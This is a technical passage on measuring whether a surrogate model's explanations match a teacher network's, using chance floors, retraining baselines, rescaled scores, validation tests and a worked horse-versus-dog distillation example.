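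Subtracting the floor, which is the agreement that remains after shuffling, can reverse a conclusion. In the comparison of language models by Chlenski and colleagues, the median agreement between attributions falls from 0.451 to 0.404 when only passage sentences count. The floor falls further, from 0.175 to 0.017, so agreement above it rises from 0.28 to 0.39.

The second floor comes from a fixed map that always marks the centre, where photographers usually put the subject. If the teacher's map on a nine-cell grid has 0.6 in the middle cell and 0.05 in each of the others, a map that marks only the middle cell has a cosine of 0.97 with it and a Pearson correlation of 1, even though it doesn't depend on the photograph. The average of all the teacher's maps is a better fixed map because it also captures patterns such as low values for the sky.

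The third floor is the score of a student of the same design trained without the teacher. It shows how much agreement comes from learning the same task, as it did for output agreement. If the distilled student's maps score no higher than this, distillation has not brought its explanations closer to the teacher's.

Some comparisons need their own floor. *CASE* (2025) tested whether pixel maps change when the explainer is applied to a different class, and reports that for some networks and layers, most explainers' maps did not differ significantly between classes. In such cases, the teacher's map for "horse" may match the student's maps for "dog" and "horse" equally well. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* uses a localisation score for lesions in brain scans. The floor for a localisation score is the share of the image inside the outline, so a map spread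 evenly over an image scores 0.4 if the outline covers 40% of it.

### The retraining baseline and the rescaled score

For the reference point, the researcher trains the teacher's design again on the same data from a new random start, explains both copies with the same explainer, and measures their agreement. This is the retraining baseline. With $s$ for the surrogate's score, $f$ for the floor and $r$ for the retraining baseline, the rescaled score is

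$$\frac{s-f}{r-f}$$

A score of 0.70 with a floor of 0.55 and a baseline of 0.75 becomes 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. A score of 0.50 with a floor of 0.05 and a baseline of 0.55 becomes 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. The second surrogate covers more of the distance between the floor and what retraining achieves, although its raw score is 0.20 lower.

The formula resembles the one for rescaling deletion scores, but here the result can exceed 1. The two copies of the teacher learned from the same data but not from each other. A student trained to copy a teacher also learns from that teacher's probabilities, and sometimes its features or maps, for every training image. It can therefore learn quirks that a retrained copy would not repeat, such as favoring the horse's left ear. In the first example, a student that scored 0.85 would have a rescaled score of 1.5, and a perfect copy would have 2.25.

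The score a surrogate needs depends on whether it is meant to explain one particular teacher or networks of that kind in general. A rescaled score of 1 means that the surrogate indicates the reasons for the teacher's decisions as well as another network trained the same way would. That is enough for a claim about what networks of this kind tend to learn from these data. It is a weak result for a claim about one teacher already in use, since few people would accept the reasons for a retrained network's decisions as an explanation of that teacher's. A surrogate meant to explain a particular teacher should score above 1.

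If the student has the same design as the teacher, a student trained without the teacher is just a retrained copy, so using it as the floor would make the denominator zero. The wrong-image floor avoids this problem.

The baseline also depends on what the researcher changes between copies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only the random dropout of units. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally lowered the overlap between explanations most, and changing everything at once had about the same effect. Copies that share their starting weights would therefore give too high a baseline.

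### How far retrained networks differ

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with different random seeds, data orders and dropout rates, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell which network an explanation came from. If the classifier is right with frequency $a$, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

$$1-2\,|a-0.5|$$

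Two of the digit-reading networks could be told apart 97.3% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.054. With SHAP, average consistency was 0.33 for a DenseNet-121 that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, 0.07 for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and 0 for a ResNet18 on the same digits. The ResNet18s were all about 99.4% accurate. Support vector machines scored 0.94.

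Two networks' explanations can be nearly identical and still have a consistency of 0. If one network's maps always give the top-left pixel 0.02 and the other's always give it 0.01, a classifier can separate them from that pixel alone, even if every other value is identical. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small differences. It shows that retraining changes the explanations, but not by how much.

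Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, give figures that are easier to use because they report a floor as well as the baseline. They used the plain gradient as the explainer. For each dataset, they compared one network's explanations of different inputs, then compared explanations of the same input from networks that differed only in their random seed.

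| Data | Top-five overlap, different inputs | Top-five overlap, retrained networks | Pearson, different inputs | Pearson, retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Adult incomes | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Taiwanese loans | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
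| Colon tissue | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The baseline is high for colon tissue and adult incomes, so an agreement score on those data can be informative. For German loans, the explanations from two retrained networks share, on average, only slightly more than one of their top five features. One network's explanations of two different applicants share almost as many. A surrogate could match the baseline there with a score of 0.27 and still be almost useless as an explanation. Reports should therefore always give the rescaled score with the floor and baseline used to calculate it.

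On Fashion-MNIST, the floor and baseline for Pearson correlation are equal, so the rescaled score is undefined. For structural similarity, the floor (different images in one network) is 0.50, which is higher than the baseline (the same image in retrained networks) of 0.25. This is probably because each network's gradients have their own pattern that appears on every image. A better floor for comparing two models would pair the teacher's map of one image with the surrogate's map of another, which would leave this pattern out.

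Black and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and removed a single training example. On the German loans, which had 800 examples, this reduced the top-five overlap to 0.49. In this second set of networks, the Fashion-MNIST floor for Pearson correlation was 0.90 instead of 0.61, so a researcher can't reuse a floor from another study, even one that used the same data and measure.

Apicella and colleagues compared only networks that gave the same label to the same input, so differing labels cannot explain why their ResNet-20s had different top pixels. For images, requiring the networks to be within 0.1 rather than 3 percentage points of the best accuracy hardly changed how well their explanations agreed. Two random selections of 10% of a map's values overlap by about 10% on average, both for small tables and for CIFAR-10, where 10% of a map is about 307 values. A larger map only makes the overlap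 vary less, although the researchers suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10.

Retraining only part of a network gives different results. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They kept several pretrained networks fixed and trained ten small prediction layers on top of each. The pixel maps were mostly stable across the ten versions of each network but agreed only weakly between networks, even when the predictions were about equally good. They averaged each network's ten maps before comparing networks, so random variation between training runs explains little of this disagreement. The ten versions were stable partly because they shared the same features, so their agreement would be too high a baseline for a student that learned its own features.

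A surrogate often differs from its teacher in type as well as design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values between pairs of models that gave the same predictions, using 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Agreement was strong between models of the same type and much weaker between types, such as decision trees and linear models. One reason is that a linear model's SHAP value for a feature is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. The value for education therefore cannot depend on experience, even if education affects the teacher's output only for experienced people. A linear surrogate of that teacher may never reach the retraining baseline, and the low score is then a correct finding about the surrogate.

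Coarser explanations vary less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) correlates models' rankings of image regions over a whole dataset. It reports that the correlations remained stable across training seeds for two network designs, although individual maps can change. A researcher making a claim about regions therefore doesn't need to compare pixels.

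#### Training examples

Example-based explanations also need a retraining baseline. Luo and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples, against 2.5% by chance. If two training runs of the same model shared 45%, the rescaled score would be (41.5 − 2.5)/(45 − 2.5), or 0.92, but it would fall to 0.45 if they shared 90%. Their comparison has no such baseline, so we can't tell whether the score is high or low.

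A baseline from another study would not establish what agreement score is good enough, because influence functions were fairly stable between runs for the models trained on synthetic tables but very sensitive to the random seed in *f-INE*.

### Noise in the explainer or different reasoning?

Retrained networks may have different explanations because the explainer is unreliable or because the networks rely on different things. Dembinsky and colleagues note the same ambiguity for a single strange-looking map, which may result from a problem with the model or with the explainer.

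Some explainers are random, so they give different maps of the same network on different runs. *SAM* (2020) measured this variation by starting one explainer, which searches for the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction, from five random masks. The general remedy is to run the explainer twice on each model. Chlenski and colleagues use the correlation between runs to calculate the highest agreement the two models can reach. If two runs correlate at 0.9 for the teacher and 0.8 for the surrogate, the squared correlation between the two models' maps can be at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

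Watson and colleagues argue that the explanations in their experiments varied because the networks differed, not because the explainer did. Retraining a support vector machine gives nearly the same model, and SHAP then gave nearly the same explanations, so random error in SHAP cannot account for the neural networks' low scores. Watson and colleagues also found only weak correlations (0.4 and −0.3) between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, but this argument is weaker because it rests on about a dozen kinds of model.

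Even a deterministic explainer can respond to internal details that don't affect the network's answer. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines a popular way of making pixel maps for vision transformers. The method applies the network's final classification layer to every patch of the image, as if each patch were the summary from which the network normally predicts. With DeiT-B, a transformer of standard size, patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than background patches on 92.2% of images. With DeiT-S, a smaller version, they did so on 1.4%. DeiT-S's maps are nearly always inverted, although it classifies well.

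Schaffer and colleagues prove that opposite maps like these do not imply that the two networks have opposite reasons. For a simple task, they show that a one-layer transformer can carry out the best possible rule in infinitely many ways, some with normal maps and some with inverted ones. In their controlled experiments, the task and data changed only the probability of each kind of map, so two training runs under the same conditions can end with opposite maps.

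Gradients have a related weakness. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every possible input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. This is possible because the gradients are computed from the classifiers' scores, and different scores can produce the same labels. For example, if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the scores $x_1+1$ and $x_2+1$ are always positive, so both classifiers label every input "yes", but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

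There is also good evidence that retrained networks behave differently. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of Apicella and colleagues' ResNet-20s disagreed on the label, though all the networks were about 86% accurate. This figure doesn't depend on an explainer. Their comparison of explanations also gave similar patterns with occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output, so the patterns are hard to attribute to a quirk of gradients. However, Apicella and colleagues warn against inferring that the networks work by different mechanisms.

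Both causes are therefore real. To find out which one dominates in a given case, a researcher can cover the same regions for two retrained networks and compare the drops in score. If the networks' maps correlate at 0.3 but their drops correlate at 0.9, the explainer is the problem, and a different one will give a more useful baseline. If the drops correlate at 0.35, the networks themselves differ, and the low baseline results from training.

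### When explainers disagree about the teacher

The teacher's explanations are also uncertain, because they depend on which explainer is used. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. According to Thackshanaramana's summary of their study, they applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based explainers to the same trained models, got substantially different answers, and found that practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them.

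The baseline can also vary with the explainer. For the chest X-ray networks, Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 0.33 using SHAP and 0.17 using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Each explainer therefore needs its own floor and retraining baseline, because dividing a score from one explainer by a baseline from another gives a meaningless number.

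Suppose a surrogate has a rescaled agreement score of 1.1 with HiResCAM and 0.3 with integrated gradients. Averaging them to 0.7 would not help, because at least one explainer may be wrong about the teacher. The researcher can cover the regions where the teacher's two maps differ and see which map better predicts the drop in the teacher's score. If HiResCAM does clearly better, its result deserves more weight. If neither map does, the researcher cannot tell from these two agreement scores whether the surrogate explains the teacher.

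The researcher should choose the explainer using only the teacher, before seeing the surrogate's scores. Otherwise they could easily try five explainers and publish the one that gives the highest agreement.

### Testing the measure

A researcher can also check that the agreement score responds to a change in reasoning when there certainly is one.

#### Randomised weights

The first test comes from Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation failed it because its maps stayed the same when the network's weights were randomised. To apply it to an agreement measure, the researcher randomises the surrogate's weights from the top layer down and recomputes its agreement with the teacher at each step. The score should fall to about the floor as the surrogate's answers become random.

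A network with random weights usually scores above zero. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared a trained network's maps for 100 ImageNet photographs with its maps after all its weights were randomised. The average cosine similarity was 0.357, the Pearson correlation 0.278 and the overlap of the highlighted regions 0.042. A surrogate with a cosine similarity of 0.40 would therefore score scarcely better than the randomised network.

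Newer explainers can fail too. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of several networks changed the predicted class on between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from LeGrad, an explainer for transformers, kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. A teacher and a student could therefore predict different classes and still get a near-perfect agreement score with LeGrad. Maps that combined gradients and activations passed the test, and for two networks their correlation with the originals fell below the correlation between maps of different images.

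The similarity measure also affects the test. When Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the final layer of their transformer, rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation. The test should therefore use the same measure as the later comparison of the surrogate with the teacher.

Passing the randomization test is only weak evidence that an explainer is faithful. An explainer that returned pure noise would pass perfectly, because its maps before and after randomization would never match. A failure also needs some interpretation. If only the top layers are randomized, the lower ones still detect the same edges and textures, so part of the map may legitimately stay the same.

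#### A planted cue

A harder test uses surrogates known to reason differently. The researcher trains a teacher on photographs in which every horse has a watermark and no other animal does. One student learns from the same photographs, and the other learns from photographs watermarked at random, so the watermark doesn't help it tell a horse from a dog.

Before using any maps, the researcher has to confirm that the students turned out as intended. They did if erasing the watermark lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.95 to 0.30 in the teacher and from 0.93 to 0.35 in the first student, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 in the second. A good agreement measure should then score the first student higher than the second on almost every photograph. If cosine similarity does so on 54% of photographs and rank correlation on 93%, rank correlation is the better choice for this kind of cue.

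More students make the test more informative. With watermarks on 60%, 80% and 100% of the horse images, the students should rely on the watermarks to different degrees, and the agreement score should increase with that reliance.

The main criticism is that planted cues are usually easy to see. A measure that detects a watermark in a corner may miss a cue that covers the whole photograph, like the traces of JPEG compression that some prototype networks learned to use. A pixel map could hardly show such a cue, since compression affects every pixel. The test should therefore include the kind of cue the researcher is worried about. The test also requires training a new teacher, so it validates the measure without examining the original teacher.

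#### FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, makes this possible for several parts at once. A program draws every bird from a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, and each species has its own combination of versions of these parts. The program can redraw the same bird without its beak, and the drop in a network's score shows how important the beak is to that network. Some training images also lack parts, so the network has been trained on birds like this. The benchmark judges explainers against these drops, for example by checking whether they rank the parts in the right order.

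The same data can test an agreement measure. For each student, the researcher removes each part in turn and correlates the resulting drops in the student's score with those in the teacher's. Suppose the correlations for three students are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A measure that gives them 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 ranks them correctly, but one that gives them 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81 ranks the student with the lowest correlation first.

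The cartoon birds in FunnyBirds are much simpler than photographs, where parts overlap and the background can be informative. A measure that fails on FunnyBirds is unlikely to work on photographs, but one that succeeds on FunnyBirds may still fail on photographs.

### A worked evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a network that labels photographs as "horse" or "dog", and a researcher has distilled it into a student model to explain its decisions. The researcher claims that the image regions that matter most to the student also matter most to the teacher, the original network. A reviewer suspects that the teacher relies on a watermark, so the researcher adds a second claim, that the student responds to the watermark as the teacher does.

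Before looking at any results, the researcher chooses HiResCAM as the explainer because it best predicted the drops in the teacher's score, and rank correlation as the measure because it passed the planted-cue test. Both maps explain the teacher's answer. The researcher also trains five copies of the teacher from new random starts and calculates the floor from pairs of different photographs with the same label.

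The test set has 2,000 photographs that neither model has trained on. The teacher labels 1,800 of them correctly:

| Photographs | Same label (%) | Student's score | Floor | Retraining baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 91.0 | 0.594 | 0.298 | 0.584 | 1.03 |
| Teacher right (1,800) | 95.6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Teacher wrong (200) | 50.0 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

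The student's overall agreement score is slightly higher than a retrained copy's. But on the photographs that the teacher gets wrong, the student gives the teacher's answer only half the time, and its maps are much less like the teacher's than a retrained copy's are. These are only a tenth of the photographs, so the failure barely affects the overall score.

To calculate an interval for the rescaled score, the researcher draws 2,000 photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the student's score, the floor and the baseline. When this is done 1,000 times, 95% of the rescaled scores fall between 1.00 and 1.07. The researcher has to draw whole photographs rather than single cells because the cells of one map are not independent. Chlenski and colleagues likewise resampled whole prompts.

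This interval leaves out the randomness of training. The five copies' agreement with the teacher ranges from 0.55 to 0.62. Using the lowest as the baseline would give a rescaled score of 1.17, and using the highest would give 0.92. The evidence therefore shows that the student is about as good as a retrained copy, but not that it is better. To recommend the distillation method and not just this student, the researcher would also need to train several students from different random starts. The teacher stays the same throughout, because the claim is about that teacher.

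For the second claim, the researcher takes 500 more watermarked photographs of horses that both models label "horse" and fills in the watermark with realistic background. The teacher now labels 300 of them "dog". Filling in an equally large patch elsewhere changes its label on only five, so the watermark is clearly the cause. The student switches to "dog" on 120 of those 300 photographs and on 20 of the other 200. The two models still agree on 60% of the altered photographs, but the student reproduces only 40% of the teacher's changes. The retrained copies reproduce 77% on average.

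Comparing the maps did not reveal this because the watermark fills only one region of many, and rank correlation counts every region equally. When the teacher is right, the student is an acceptable guide to which regions matter, about as good as a retrained copy. The company should not use the student to explain the teacher's mistakes or to argue that the teacher ignores the watermark.
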